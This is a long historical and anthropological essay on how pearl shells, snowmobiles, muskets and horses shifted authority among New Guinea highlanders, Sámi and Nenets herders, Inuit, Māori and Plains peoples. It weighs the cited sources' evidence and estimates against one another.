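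This control was probably not very old. In *New Guinea Stone Age Trade*, Hughes (1977) was surprised by how much the supply of shell valuables had grown within living memory, before any European arrived. He had expected to reconstruct a stable trading system. Pearl shells may not have reached the highlands until the late nineteenth century, or even the 1920s. The big-men the prospectors met in 1933 may have owed their positions to an earlier increase in shells that was small enough for them to control.

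The next increase was too large for that. Prospectors and officials flew in shells and paid a pearl shell for a pig and a few cowries or other small shells for vegetables. They also paid in shells for labour at the gold diggings. According to Barron, Ian Hughes estimated that Europeans distributed at least five million shells of all kinds in the central highlands during the 1930s, and perhaps twice that. The population was probably under a million.

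A man could now get shells by selling food or digging, without an exchange partner. *Transformations of Monetary Symbols in the Highlands of Papua New Guinea* (Stewart and Strathern 2002) mentions a Hagen man, Ru-Kundil, whose family paid part of the bride-price for his first wife in small shells. His father had earned them by the handful on a plantation three miles from home. Barron concludes that big-men lost influence as they lost their monopoly, and that many more men entered moka.

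Shells therefore strengthened big-men among the Siane and weakened them around Hagen. The most likely reason is that the shells reached the two groups in different ways. No European lived among the Siane before 1945, so shells reached them as ceremonial payments, which big-men handled. At Hagen, Europeans paid shells to anyone with vegetables to sell.

The regional trade in pearl shells also changed direction. The shells used to reach Hagen through the Southern Highlands. After aircraft began flying them in to Hagen, people there kept the best and passed inferior ones south to the groups who had once supplied them.

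### What a bride cost

Barron reports figures from Father William Ross, a missionary who reached Mount Hagen in 1934, that show how a marriage payment could grow while the shells in it lost value. Ross said that eight pearl shells and eight pigs had once been enough for a marriage. By 1972 a family might give sixteen pigs worth about $800, up to thirty-two pearl shells worth $320, and some cash.

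The number of shells a groom's family had to provide had quadrupled, from eight to thirty-two, and the number of pigs had doubled. But the thirty-two shells were worth fewer pigs than the original eight had been. Before Europeans came, one pearl shell bought a large pig, so eight shells were worth about eight pigs. In 1972 a pig cost about $50 and a shell $10, so thirty-two shells were worth a little over six pigs.

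These are one man's figures, for two dates almost forty years apart, and the pigs may not have been the same size. They also leave out the return gift from the bride's family. But the total payment had clearly not fallen. With the shells counted at their value in pigs, it had gone from about sixteen pigs to about twenty-two, plus the cash. Young men could get shells more easily, but they still needed help to marry because they had to find the pigs.

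Some families had already lost interest in shells. In the same year, Ross recorded a marriage payment of eight pigs and $700 in cash. The man who gave it said the other side did not want shells.

### Peace and more payments

The effect of the new shells is hard to separate from that of colonial peace, which gave men new reasons to exchange valuables just as they acquired more of them. Strathern wrote that moka exchange grew vigorously around Hagen after the Europeans arrived, and replaced warfare. Clans that had stopped fighting still had old killings to settle, and men tried to outdo their rivals in the compensation they paid. More shells made this possible, but without the peace men would have had fewer such payments to make.

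Among the Siane, the sequence is easier to follow because the bigger ceremonies and larger payments began before the patrols. In late 1944, during a war and a dysentery epidemic, local leaders from clans outside the fighting asked the Europeans to arbitrate. The patrol that came burned the weapons in a single fire, bought pigs with pearl shells and gave a feast for both sides. Salisbury points out that the patrol leader acted just as a big-man should when making peace. People kept calling patrol officers by their word for a big-man.

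Real big-men, however, had no police and could not appoint one another. Early patrols recognised local leaders more or less indiscriminately by giving them rings and belts. The regular administration later chose its own headmen, and those it passed over resented the choice. The new officials had to be washed and wearing clean clothes when they met government officers, and Salisbury's sales records show them buying more and more soap.

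### From shells to coffee and councils

Money was harder for big-men to control than pearl shells had been. After the Second World War, highland households grew coffee on their own land and sold it for Australian currency (MacWilliam 2018). People around Hagen gradually stopped using pearl shells in moka between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. Ru-Kundil recalled in 1999 that nobody had made a speech proposing the change, and that people had noticed money could buy things and shells could not. Stewart and Strathern add that people at Hagen came to think the whites had at first tricked them by holding back their own real money.

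The older leaders responded by bringing money into moka. In August 1964 one Hagen clan presented another with £317 10s, an early instance of cash in these exchanges. Young men of the two clans had been gambling at cards together, and a senior big-man named Ndamba said the gift was partly meant to prevent sorcery against those of his own clan. Stewart and Strathern think he and other older men hoped moka would steady the young and restore some of their own control. In Ndamba's group, twelve of the twenty men had earlier received £51 from the other clan. They now added £36 and gave back £87. The givers laid the money out in rows, as they used to lay out shells.

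The older men tried to direct the event but only partly succeeded. The younger men crowded round the money and did the counting, and one shouted that all this came from business and coffee. Another established leader, who had received money in the earlier round and does not appear to have contributed to the return, made a speech but had trouble getting anyone to listen. Ruri, the big-man's son who had started the sequence, sat on the elected local council, which was two years old, and was trying to record the totals on paper.

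Elections gave ambitious men another way to lead. By the time of *The Rope of Moka*, people in the area were voting for both local councils and a national House of Assembly. Barron writes that the influx of shells had produced more big-men, some of whom went on to parliament. Paias Wingti, who became prime minister in the 1980s, was the son of the big-man who had welcomed the first prospectors to the Wahgi Valley. His family shows that a leader could lose his monopoly of shells and still have a good deal to pass on, though one case can't show how most big-men's sons fared.

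## How did the snowmobile change standing among reindeer herders?

Reindeer herders needed cash every winter for snowmobile petrol, oil and spare parts, whereas a steel axe costs almost nothing to keep. In northern Finland, these costs favoured men who already owned many reindeer and held influential positions. Poorer herders borrowed machines, struggled to pay for their own or gave up herding. On the Russian tundra, herders kept their reindeer sledges and the snowmobile mattered much less.

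The best-known study is *The Snowmobile Revolution* (1973, updated in 1987) by the anthropologist Pertti Pelto. He did fieldwork among the Skolt Sámi of Sevettijärvi, in the Finnish municipality of Inari, in 1958 and 1959, and returned in 1967. Unlike Sharp and Salisbury, he knew the community before the new tool arrived, and could compare who owned reindeer in 1958 with who owned them in 1971.

### The first buyers

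Herders in Utsjoki, the parish to the north, had snowmobiles first. Helander-Renvall, in *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology*, traces Finland's first snowmobile to a schoolteacher who bought a Canadian Ski-Doo in late 1961 for fishing trips and hauling wood. Herders in Utsjoki's Kaldoaivi district took an interest, and in 1962 their herding association bought two for members to try. A few other herders got their own. The area was remote, but adoption was made easier by a local Sámi man who owned a repair garage, a mechanic in a nearby village, and a bank that arranged loans.

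The ethnologist Ludger Müller-Wille did fieldwork in Utsjoki in 1968 and 1969. In *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions*, Müller-Wille and Pelto (1971) describe the first four herders to use snowmobiles as wealthy, young and active men who already held influential positions in the association and who persuaded the others. Within about four years, Utsjoki's herders had given up the reindeer sled. The last man to travel by sled, a 70-year-old, bought a snowmobile in the winter of 1966–67. Helander-Renvall reports 60 snowmobiles across the northern districts by the winter of 1963–64 and 335 a couple of years later.

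The snowmobile therefore reached Utsjoki through men others already followed, much as the wagon reached Choulik through its headman. It also seems to have given those men more control. According to Helander-Renvall, herders with modern equipment came to dominate herding in Kaldoaivi, and those who preferred skis found it increasingly hard to keep using them.

### A roundup by machine

Reindeer in these districts graze unattended, so their owners have to gather them before choosing which to slaughter. Before 1962, men with sleds and skis stayed out with the animals for several weeks at a time and managed only one or two main roundups a season.

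Müller-Wille and Pelto report that by 1968–69, eight to ten snowmobile drivers would set out from different places to search about 2,000 square kilometres. They drove each small group of reindeer to an agreed hilltop, left it there unguarded overnight and went home, 30 to 60 kilometres away. They did this day after day until they had 1,000 to 1,500 animals, then spent two or three days driving the herd to the corral. That season, about forty snowmobiles brought in 5,110 reindeer for six main roundups, and the owners sold 1,750 of them.

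A man on skis could not keep up with the snowmobiles. Men on foot or skis were still needed at the end to coax the reindeer into the corral, because snowmobiles frightened the animals when they were near it. But the drivers had found the reindeer and brought them there, and a herder who could not join the search probably had little say in how it went. Müller-Wille and Pelto concluded that herders without a snowmobile had to buy one, which was a severe financial burden, or drop out.

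Early in 1963, herders from Muddusjärvi, a district in Inari, were having trouble gathering their reindeer and hired Kaldoaivi men with snowmobiles to help. The Muddusjärvi herders were impressed enough to buy their own, but the Kaldoaivi methods had to be adapted to Inari's conifer forests, steep hills and tangled waterways. The Skolts in particular combined snowmobiles with skiers and herding dogs. This took more work, but men and dogs could lead a herd into the corral more easily than machines could. Good skiers remained more useful among the Skolts than in Utsjoki, though households that wanted a snowmobile faced the same kinds of bills.

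### A household's accounts

Pelto used the term "de-localization" for a community's growing dependence on energy, goods and decisions from outside. It is clearest in household expenses. A family that travelled by reindeer sled could use animals from its own herd, which found their own food. A snowmobile cost $1,000 to $1,400 in Finland in 1969, and its owners then had to keep buying petrol and parts that nobody in the village could make.

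Eric Hoshang Pavri (2005), in *The Steel Dog in the Canadian Arctic*, cites a 1972 calculation of snowmobile running costs in Pond Inlet, an Inuit community in Arctic Canada. An average hunter there used 65 gallons of petrol a month, at $1.10 a gallon. With oil and repairs, he spent $134.40 a month, twice the cost of running a car in southern Canada. Nine months at that rate came to about $1,210. Pavri also cites an estimate that the average Arctic wage earner's net income in the 1960s was $1,195 a year. Prices and distances were different in Finland, but Skolt households also had to pay for petrol, oil and repairs.

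Herders raised the money for a snowmobile and its fuel mainly by selling reindeer. Suppose, for illustration, that these cost as much as ten reindeer a year. A herder with 400 animals would have to sell 2.5% of his herd each year, while a herder with 40 would have to sell 25%, in addition to the animals his family ate. Unless enough calves survived, the smaller herder would start the next winter with fewer animals and the same petrol bill. He could also expect to own a smaller share of the reindeer at every roundup.

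The snowmobile seems to have widened the gap between richer and poorer herders. Helander-Renvall writes that mechanisation raised the slaughter rate and gradually depleted some herders' resources, while those who could afford the equipment could take part in all the work needed to maintain or enlarge a herd. Pelto called this gap "techno-economic differentiation" and thought it was dividing a formerly egalitarian community into social strata.

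Stammler (2009), in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra*, reports Pelto's finding that some people who could not afford snowmobiles and chainsaws borrowed them from richer neighbours and did not return to manual work. Unlike a Yir Yoront elder with a stone axe, a Finnish lender had his advantage because he could afford the machine. Stammler does not say whether the borrowers also deferred to the lenders in other matters, so the borrowing is good evidence that they depended on the lenders but only weak evidence that the lenders had authority over them.

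Decisions made outside Sevettijärvi also affected people who never drove a snowmobile. *Unstitched ethnic revivalism* (2010), a blog post, quotes a passage about Skolt women from Pelto's 1987 preface. Finland had made housewives eligible for unemployment benefits and added traditional handicrafts to its vocational training. The post notes that these women had not necessarily thought of themselves as unemployed. They now received a daily allowance and travel costs for attending classes in weaving, leatherwork and making married women's headdresses. Skolt women had begun to revive weaving before officials started paying for lessons in the women's own traditional skills.

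### Why herders left

In 1951, all the Skolts in Sevettijärvi made part of their living from reindeer. By 2002, only a quarter of the 220 Skolts there did, according to *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi* (Itkonen, 2018). Panu Itkonen, an anthropologist who lived in the village for 15 months, cites Pelto's claim that rising costs forced many people out of herding after snowmobiles arrived. But Itkonen's counts are fifty years apart, and we can't tell from them how many households left because of snowmobiles.

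The state was also concentrating reindeer among fewer owners. After Finland joined the European Union in 1995, it began to subsidise only owners with at least 80 reindeer. Soon after the policy began, 85 per cent of Sevettijärvi's herders objected to it. In 2002, 18 of the village's 41 active herding households were below the threshold, and only two had more than 400 reindeer. A small owner who gave up in those years may have been able to pay for petrol but unable to compete with a subsidised neighbour.

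The Skolts had lost control of much larger decisions before the snowmobile arrived. Most Sevettijärvi families came from Suenjel, in the Petsamo region. According to *Skolt Sami and Industrialization* (Itkonen 2021), Suenjel's Village Meeting still decided in the 1930s how people used its territory and natural resources. In 1930 the meeting asked the Finnish government to recognise its right to control the area, but officials had not settled the matter when war broke out in 1939. The Skolts left Petsamo for the last time in 1943, and Finland ceded it to the Soviet Union the next year. The Finnish state now owns most of the land and water in the area where they settled.

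Stammler argues more generally that it is an overstatement to credit mechanised transport with all the changes in the north. Northern peoples had been changing long before the snowmobile, he says, and large-scale reindeer herding was itself an innovation. His objection is stronger against claims about the whole Sámi way of life than against Pelto's narrower point about cost, because a herder who cannot pay for a machine is at a disadvantage whatever else is changing.

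Itkonen also identified 19 helpful forms of cooperation and reciprocity among herders in Sevettijärvi. In one, which he likens to a help bank, a person helps someone in the community without payment and expects that somebody, not necessarily the person they helped, will help them one day. Herders driving animals into an enclosure also looked after absent owners' reindeer without charge.

Itkonen found that as individual herds grew, fewer households worked side by side as equals when they separated the animals for slaughter. Each large owner relied more on his own family, in more hierarchical groups. Some authority became more concentrated inside the household, and neighbours had less to do with one another. Itkonen blames both machines and state policy. But he observed much of this change after 2002, when the Skolts had been using snowmobiles for nearly forty years, so the subsidies are a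 likelier immediate cause of that part.

### Learning the land

Old herders could lose their standing as well as their reindeer. They knew the terrain, the weather and the animals, and younger men had learned from them. The snowmobile might have made their advice seem unnecessary. Young men were its keenest supporters. Helander-Renvall writes that some of them lacked proper skill in judging snow, weather or reindeer and concentrated on what the machine could do.

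She argues, however, that driving also took them to places where they could learn these things, and that drivers still needed this knowledge. In Northern Sámi, *cuoŋu* is a hard crust on the snow. Reindeer can walk on it but cannot easily dig through it to reach lichen, so they scatter in search of food. When the crust softens it becomes *moarri*, which in spring can turn into *soavli*, an icy slush. Reindeer struggle in it, and a snowmobile may be unable to cross bogs or lakes. A herder who can foresee the change knows where his animals may go and whether he can follow them.

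This is a good reason to doubt that speed made older people's knowledge worthless. It is weaker evidence that the young learned as much as before, because Helander-Renvall does not compare what herders of the same age knew before and after the snowmobile. She also cites research finding that many young herders were satisfied with technical knowledge picked up outside traditional Sámi settings. They may have kept asking their elders about snow while relying on a mechanic for the machine.

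### Reindeer on the Russian tundra

A factory in Rybinsk developed the main Soviet snowmobile, the Buran, from a 1967 Canadian model, and herders began to receive it in the mid to late 1970s. Florian Stammler, an anthropologist who worked in the European Russian North and West Siberia between 1998 and 2007, found that the snowmobile had not replaced the reindeer sledge. He calls his evidence anecdotal because he gathered it while studying other things. But he saw herders at work in several regions, and they gave him practical reasons for keeping their sledges.

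Many camps were hundreds of kilometres from the nearest village with spare parts, and petrol was scarce or very expensive, even in regions that produced oil. "Fuel is growing on the pastures around you," one Nenets herder said of his reindeer. He added that if one of them broke down, he could eat it and drive on with the rest.

The Nenets also had less to gain from the snowmobile. Sámi herders in Finland had often watched and rounded up their animals on skis, so the snowmobile let them sit down and go faster. Nenets herders had good dogs to help and had been riding on sledges pulled by reindeer for centuries, so for them, as Stammler puts it, the change was only "from driving to driving".

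To Soviet planners, modern transport meant aeroplanes, helicopters and tracked vehicles. They used these to supply the herds and, in some regions, to fly herders in for one or two months at a time and take them back to a village. They gave snowmobiles to work teams for collective use. Even among private herders, Stammler heard people say that their household owned three Buran snowmobiles, whereas a Finnish herder would more likely have named each machine's owner. If a whole household or work team owns a snowmobile, one member cannot so easily use it to make the others depend on him.

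Russian herders were still subject to outsiders, because collective farms and their planners directed much of their work. The end of Soviet subsidies was disastrous where people had come to depend on state vehicles. Herding collapsed in Chukotka, in the far east, partly because nobody could afford to maintain the transport. On the Yamal Peninsula, in West Siberia, herders who still had trained sledge reindeer could rely on them.

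Snowmobiles were more common in the Murmansk region, which borders Finland and has railways, roads and several cities. This fits Stammler's explanation about fuel and parts. But herders there also worked more like the Sámi in Finland, so the Murmansk case cannot show whether supplies or herding methods mattered more.

Snowmobiles did change some people's lives in Yamal. Families used them to bring in several tons of supplies before the thaw. Visitors could stay in town longer, because sledge reindeer needed pasture within 24 to 36 hours and a snowmobile did not. Young men drove from camp to camp to see friends and find wives. Yet people still exchanged trained reindeer and gave them as bride-price, and the winner of a reindeer race often won a snowmobile. Stammler expected mobile phones to change life on the tundra more than snowmobiles had.

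His account of the snowmobile is now partly out of date. Yaptik (2021), in *Homo technicus mobilis in Yamal*, reports from fieldwork between 2018 and 2020 that almost every herding family had one, so only an expensive model showed a family's standing. Reindeer remained central and helped to pay for the new equipment. Some drivers, known as "Buranists", traded and carried information between the camps and the settlements. That could make them gatekeepers, although a family with its own snowmobile can usually go to town itself.

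### Hunters with wages in Arctic Canada

Snowmobiles replaced dog teams in much of the Canadian Arctic between about 1965 and 1970. Pavri reviewed historical and ethnographic accounts from several communities and thought it too simple to see this change as another cultural loss for the Inuit, as many observers did.

The Canadian government had already forced Inuit families into permanent settlements and shot their dogs to stop them from going back to seasonal camps. There was often too little game near the settlements for so many hunters. With a snowmobile, a man could hunt farther away and still come home. On Broughton Island, a trip to hunt seals at the edge of the sea ice took four or five days by dog team but twelve hours by snowmobile. In 1963, a rabies epidemic killed about 95 per cent of the dogs there. Every household then bought a snowmobile and did not replace its dogs, although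 people had already seen the machines' faults.

Elsewhere, the cost divided people much as it had in Finland. In Pond Inlet, 79 per cent of wage earners owned a snowmobile, compared with 23 per cent of full-time hunters. In Aklavik, only a tenth of the population, all wage earners, could afford one at first. People with government jobs could therefore reach the caribou faster than full-time hunters.

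On Southampton Island, however, the snowmobile let wage earners hunt in the evenings and at weekends, and they rejoined the exchanges of meat that helped to hold the community together. People also commonly shared the machines. Hoshang Pavri takes this as evidence that the values of subsistence hunting survived, and in some places grew stronger.

The evidence supports him on the custom of sharing, but it is less informative about standing, because a custom can continue while different people become the main givers. A wage earner who once had little time to hunt now had meat to offer, and often a snowmobile that others wanted to borrow. A full-time hunter still had his skill, but he was no longer one of the few who could bring home a caribou.

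## Who gained authority from muskets and horses?

A Finnish herder who refused to buy a snowmobile risked losing his living. A Māori community without muskets in the 1820s risked death, slavery or exile once its neighbours had them. On the Great Plains of North America, people with few or no horses lost hunting grounds to people with more. Communities adopted muskets and horses partly because their rivals already had them, so eager adoption does not show that they were better off afterwards.

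Much of the early gain went to those who controlled the supply. In New Zealand, these were chiefs near the harbours where foreign ships called, and on the Plains, they were men with large herds. Plenty of evidence shows that these men could force or pay others to do things, but less shows that people accepted their right to decide.

### Guns from the harbours

Māori lived in kin groups called hapū, which belonged to larger tribes, or iwi. Foreign ships stopped most often at the Bay of Islands, in the far north, where the local iwi was Ngāpuhi. In *Firearms on the fringe of empire*, Hepburn-Roper (2022) traces the gun trade through ships' manifests printed in Sydney newspapers. He concludes that Ngāpuhi had a near monopoly on firearms because so many ships stopped there, and so became the first iwi to use guns against other iwi.

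Their first muskets did Ngāpuhi little good. In 1807 or 1808, Ngāti Whātua ambushed a Ngāpuhi war party at Moremonui and routed it with clubs and other hand weapons, although some of the Ngāpuhi had muskets. Pond's *Martial arts*, a review of Ron Crosby's history *The Musket Wars* (1999), retells one account in which the Ngāti Whātua leader told his men to drop flat when they saw a musket flash and charge while the enemy reloaded. In the version told by *The Musket Wars*, a programme from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, Ngāpuhi had stopped for a meal and never got to use their guns.

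The Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika lost an uncle and two brothers that day and escaped by hiding in a swamp. According to *Hongi Hika*, a biography on the government website NZHistory, he was the undisputed leader of his people by 1815 and believed muskets would work if he had enough of them.

Hongi needed visiting ships to get muskets. In 1814 he went to Sydney and encouraged the missionary Samuel Marsden to set up a mission at the Bay of Islands under his protection. He also guaranteed the safety of visiting ships, and more of them came. The missionaries angered him by refusing to sell guns, but they supplied iron tools that helped him grow crops to trade with ships' crews for muskets. Hongi had become a gatekeeper, and leaders of other iwi and hapū complained to Marsden that he had a monopoly of the missionaries.

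Captives did much of the work that paid for the guns. In 1818 Hongi led a war party that destroyed fifty villages as far away as Tolaga Bay, on the east coast, and took some 2,000 captives. The captives grew potatoes and dressed flax, which Hongi exchanged for muskets and powder. More guns made it easier to take captives who could produce more goods to trade, and in 1821 he captured another 2,000 people. Hazel Petrie, a historian of Māori slavery, told Waatea News (2015) that Māori seem to have taken very few captives in Captain Cook's time. She linked the later increase to the demand for labour that came with the trading ships. The trade also harmed free people, and NZHistory reports that some Māori starved while pork and potatoes went to the ships.

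In 1820 Hongi travelled to England with a missionary to help compile a Māori dictionary. He met George IV and received a suit of armour and other presents. On the way home, he traded most of them in Sydney for 300 muskets. *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley, 1997) cites an estimate by visitors on a British naval ship that Ngāpuhi at the Bay of Islands had 500 muskets in 1820. If the estimate is right, Hongi's trip increased the supply by more than half.

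### Buy, flee or find a protector

Over the next few years, Hongi attacked people around what is now Auckland, in the Waikato and at Rotorua. Iwi within his reach had to find muskets of their own or move, and some of those who moved attacked others. *The Forgotten Wars* (Crosby, 2023) describes how Ngāti Toa, displaced from the west coast by their neighbours, migrated south to Kāpiti Island under their chief Te Rauparaha. From there they attacked iwi in the South Island. Another Ngāti Toa leader, Te Pehi Kupe, travelled to Britain and came back with a large supply of guns. Bentley counts forty major migrations set off by the wars.

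A few groups found a protector. The Ngāti Kahungunu leader Te Pareihe persuaded his people to leave all their other lands and defend the Māhia Peninsula. Te Wera Hauraki, a Ngāpuhi chief who had attacked them in 1820, returned with some of the captives he had taken and stayed to help defend Ngāti Kahungunu with his muskets.

The northern advantage shrank as guns spread. By 1826 a missionary estimated that there were many thousands of guns at the Bay of Islands and around the River Thames, farther south. People rebuilt their fortified villages, or pā, to withstand musket fire. Waikato forces later drove back Ngāpuhi raiders twice and chased them most of the way home.

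Traders exported more than 18,000 muskets to New Zealand during the 1830s, according to the manifests that Hepburn-Roper studied. By one estimate, 70,000 to 90,000 Māori lived there in 1840, which makes roughly one new musket for every four or five people. Yet large-scale war was becoming less common. NZHistory attributes this to the end of easy victories, the strain of long campaigns and European diseases. Muskets seem to have encouraged attacks mainly while some groups had many and others had few.

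Buyers also depended on foreigners for replacements. Bentley found that most of the guns were cheap "trade muskets", inaccurate and badly made. He also found that European traders rarely supplied better ones before the 1830s, because customers whose guns soon failed came back for more. Māori later regained some independence by learning to repair flintlocks by hand and to make powder and ammunition, though they still could not make the guns.

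### How many people died

Nobody counted the dead at the time. Bentley gives a total of some 20,000 for the 1820s and 1830s. In *Taupori Māori* (2014), an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's online national encyclopedia, the demographers Ian Pool and Tahu Kukutai estimate that war directly or indirectly killed perhaps 700 people a year between 1810 and 1840, or about 21,000 in total. Pond's review gives a much higher estimate, possibly a third to a half of the population, which would mean 33,000 to 50,000 deaths if there were 100,000 Māori to begin with.

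Some early writers claimed that the fighting killed as many as 60,000 to 80,000 people between 1820 and 1840. These figures are very hard to believe. Pool and Kukutai put Māori deaths from all causes at about 4,000 a year, or 80,000 over those twenty years, so the higher figure would leave no deaths from childbirth, old age, or the influenza and measles that ships had brought. Pool and Kukutai think disease killed more people than the wars did.

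Even so, 20,000 deaths would be a fifth of the population. NZHistory compares the wars with the First World War, in which 18,000 of more than a million New Zealanders died.

### Did the muskets cause the wars?

Crosby writes that when muskets arrived in large numbers, "suddenly one side had unstoppable power", and war parties could travel farther and do far more damage. But he does not think guns gave Māori their reasons to fight. Pond quotes him as calling the musket the "base cause" of the wars and describing utu, the repayment of an injury or a debt, as their "driving force".

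The historian Angela Ballara rejects even this, and prefers not to call them the musket wars. In *Taua* (2003), she argues that Māori had always gone to war only when peacemaking failed, and that most of these wars grew out of existing quarrels and would have happened anyway. Rawiri Taonui, a Māori studies scholar, summarises her evidence in his New Zealand Books review of *Taua*. Early writers reported more than 1,400 deaths at Kaiapoi, where she finds 300 to 500, and 1,000 at Te Tōtara, where she finds 60. Early writers also took empty land as a sign that the inhabitants were dead, although people often sheltered elsewhere during a war and came back in large numbers. Long-distance expeditions were not new either, and in at least two cases iwi with relatively few muskets set out on them.

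Some of Pond's evidence supports her argument. The largest Māori army on record, about 10,000 warriors, fought around 1790, before muskets arrived. In Tonga, chiefs had been fighting a civil war for eight years when one of them introduced muskets in 1807.

Ballara and another historian, James Belich, also attribute much of the Musket Wars to the potato, another import, which produced enough surplus food for war parties to stay away longer. Their explanation still gives a foreign novelty an important role, but that novelty is the potato rather than the musket.

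Taonui admires Ballara's research and is scathing about Crosby's earlier book, which he thinks repeated the prejudices of early Europeans. But he suspects Ballara underrates the effect of muskets when only one side had them. The high prices Māori paid are good evidence for this, because people who went hungry to buy guns must have expected them to make a large difference.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. Hongi's grievance against Ngāti Whātua came from a battle that muskets did not decide, and custom obliged him to avenge his relatives. But if he hadn't had more muskets than his enemies, he would probably not have destroyed fifty villages or taken thousands of captives. Ballara's claim that most of the wars would have happened anyway is hard to test, because every iwi had to deal with muskets within a generation. Her correction of the casualty figures is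 better supported, and it shows how widely later histories can repeat an exaggerated account of collapse.

### What a gun did for a chief's standing

Hongi led his people before he had many muskets. Guns and ships extended his influence to missionaries, sea captains and chiefs who needed access to them. In one battle, two musket balls hit him and the King's armour, an English suit of mail, saved his life. This gave him a reputation for being invulnerable, which Weber would have recognised as charisma even though it came from the armour.

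His power over his captives, by contrast, rested on force. They worked because he had seized them. Petrie says custom seems to have discouraged people from mistreating captives once they had become slaves or servants, but this does not mean that the captives accepted their captor's right to direct them.

Shooting people also brought less honour than fighting them by hand. At Kerikeringa pā, Ngāpuhi marksmen picked off the leading warriors of Ngāti Maru one by one in their fighting towers. An account of the battle likens this to shooting pigeons. Pond notes that there is no record of the marksmen gaining mana, the status that a chief could inherit or win in battle.

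She contrasts them with the Waikato chief Te Wherowhero, who was once trapped in a gully by his enemies with only a ko, a digging stick, in his hands. A Taranaki warrior aimed a musket at him, but Te Rauparaha, who was on the warrior's side, kicked it away and said that such a chief should not die like a dog. Te Wherowhero then fought the best Taranaki warriors one after another. Waikato people say that up to fifty of them were dead or hurt by the end, and that his mana rose throughout the country. The number comes from his own side and may well be exaggerated, but the story shows what his people admired in a leader at a time when he too was commanding men with muskets. In 1858 he became the first Māori king.

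High birth still brought respect but gave less protection. People of many iwi regarded the east coast chief Te Kani a Takirau as almost related to the gods and brought him gifts of food, but Ngāpuhi and Waikato war parties threatened him.

The wars had their most lasting effect on authority over land. Crosby writes that they permanently changed boundaries across much of the country, and that this still affects which group can assert mana over a place. Many of these boundaries were only a few years old in 1840, when Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi. According to Pond, settlements of Māori claims under the treaty have relied on the 1840 boundaries.

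### How sudden were the horses?

The Spanish brought horses to the Americas. In the usual account, few horses reached the Plains until 1680, when the Pueblo peoples of New Mexico drove out the Spanish, took their herds and began selling them. Native traders then passed horses north, and by the 1750s horses had reached the farthest parts of the northern Plains.

In 2023, William Taylor and more than eighty colleagues published *Early dispersal of domestic horses into the Great Plains and northern Rockies* in *Science*. They studied old horse bones using DNA, radiocarbon dates, chemical traces and signs of disease and injury. They found that horses were on the grasslands by the early 1600s, decades earlier than previously thought (Larson, 2023, *Horses Came To American West By Early 1600s, Study Finds*). This agrees with the oral histories of several Native peoples, who say they had horses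 before any European reached their country. The team included historians and scientists from the Lakota, Comanche and Pawnee nations.

A bone can show that a horse was present, but not how many families owned one. Horses could have reached parts of the Plains early and still have been scarce there until after 1680. They were still new to some northern people much later. In 1787, an elderly Cree man named Saukamappee told a fur trader that in about 1730 he and a party of Blackfoot had gathered round a dead horse and wondered what to call it. It reminded them of a stag that had lost its horns, but they named it the Big Dog because, like a dog, it worked for people.

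Given the new dates, we can't safely treat the horse as one sudden shock to the whole Plains. In some places, the great herds that travellers described in the early 1800s may have come two centuries after the first horses. The differences of rank those travellers described are evidence of what large herds and a busy export trade did, but we can learn little from them about what happened when a community got its first few horses.

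### The cost of staying on foot

But once horses were numerous, they spread for much the same reason as muskets. In the early eighteenth century, the Comanche moved from the Rocky Mountains onto the southern Plains, and within a generation they were fully mounted. The Apache there had horses too, but they also farmed in the river valleys, so the Comanche knew where to find them. The Comanche also wanted those valleys for winter grass and water, and by the early 1760s they had pushed nearly all the Apache to the edges of the region.

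In the north, mounted Shoshone pushed into Blackfoot hunting grounds. The Blackfoot fought back with guns, which they got from British and French traders through their Cree and Assiniboine allies, and by the 1770s the Shoshone were retreating. The Blackfoot also needed horses and were building up their own herds, while the Shoshone needed guns.

Leaders in the farming villages of the eastern Plains had good reason to resist a move to hunting on horseback. They controlled the surplus harvest and shared it out, and they would lose that role if their people left the fields to follow the bison. Most villagers stayed, though attachment to their land and the sacred importance of corn probably mattered at least as much as their leaders' interests. The Lakota, who had become mounted and mobile, besieged some of the villages and made them hand over corn.

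### Herds as private wealth

Unlike axes and muskets, horses reproduce. Individuals owned them, and a man with a spare horse could use it to hunt, trade or raid for more horses. Small differences in ownership could therefore grow, although a hard winter or an enemy raid could wipe them out.

Travellers' estimates suggest that an average Comanche or Kiowa family on the southern Plains in the early nineteenth century had about thirty-five horses and mules, five or six times as many as it needed for hunting and moving camp. Families sold the surplus. The Kiowa had names for the ranks that developed. The *óngop*, the finest or most distinguished, were at the top and owned dozens or even hundreds of spare animals. Most families were "second best" and had ten to twenty. The *kóon*, or poor, had few or none.

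Rich men on the Plains gained influence, much as New Guinea big-men did, by giving away horses and the goods they got by trading them. In return, they gained wives, prestige and political support, and the most successful came to lead bands. Such gifts sometimes helped families in the middle build up large herds, but it was hard to rise to the top while being seen to depend on someone else's generosity.

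The Kiowa did not cast off the poor, saying "They are our own people." But poor men had to borrow horses to hunt, and in return they herded the owner's animals. Their lack of horses also made it hard to marry, and some tried to run off with the wives of higher-ranking men. They evidently depended on rich men's horses without accepting rich men's advantage in marriage.

### Loans, robes and wives

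On the northern Plains, horses were scarcer and the rich were less willing to part with them. Rich owners gave away food and trade goods, often lavishly, but outside the close family they usually lent horses rather than giving them. A wealthy Blackfoot owner who lent a horse for a hunt took between half and all of the bison robes as payment. The borrower's family presumably ate the meat, so he had reason to borrow again, but he had little left to sell and could not easily save up for a horse.

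Lending horses kept borrowers coming back to the owner, as lending stone axes did among the Yir Yoront. Among the Cree, poor people and orphans often joined a rich man's camp and worked as herders and skinners for food and clothes. Rich men also won support in councils and came to monopolise leadership. It is hard to say how much of this was loyalty, since a follower might have thought the rich man a good leader or might have had nowhere better to go. The alternative was to work for a fur company's trading post, usually for very little.

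The hide trade made a large horse herd more useful to its owner. After 1830, American traders on the upper Missouri wanted bison robes, which took women a great deal of work to prepare. A mounted hunter could kill bison faster than one wife could scrape and tan the hides, so a man who wanted to sell many robes needed several wives. Families increasingly expected horses as bride-price, so only men with several to spare could keep marrying. They traded the robes their wives made for guns, blankets and tools that a leader could give away. In the mid-nineteenth century, the fur trader Charles Larpenteur described Blackfoot "big men" with five or six wives, fifty to a hundred horses and more than $2,000 a year in trade.

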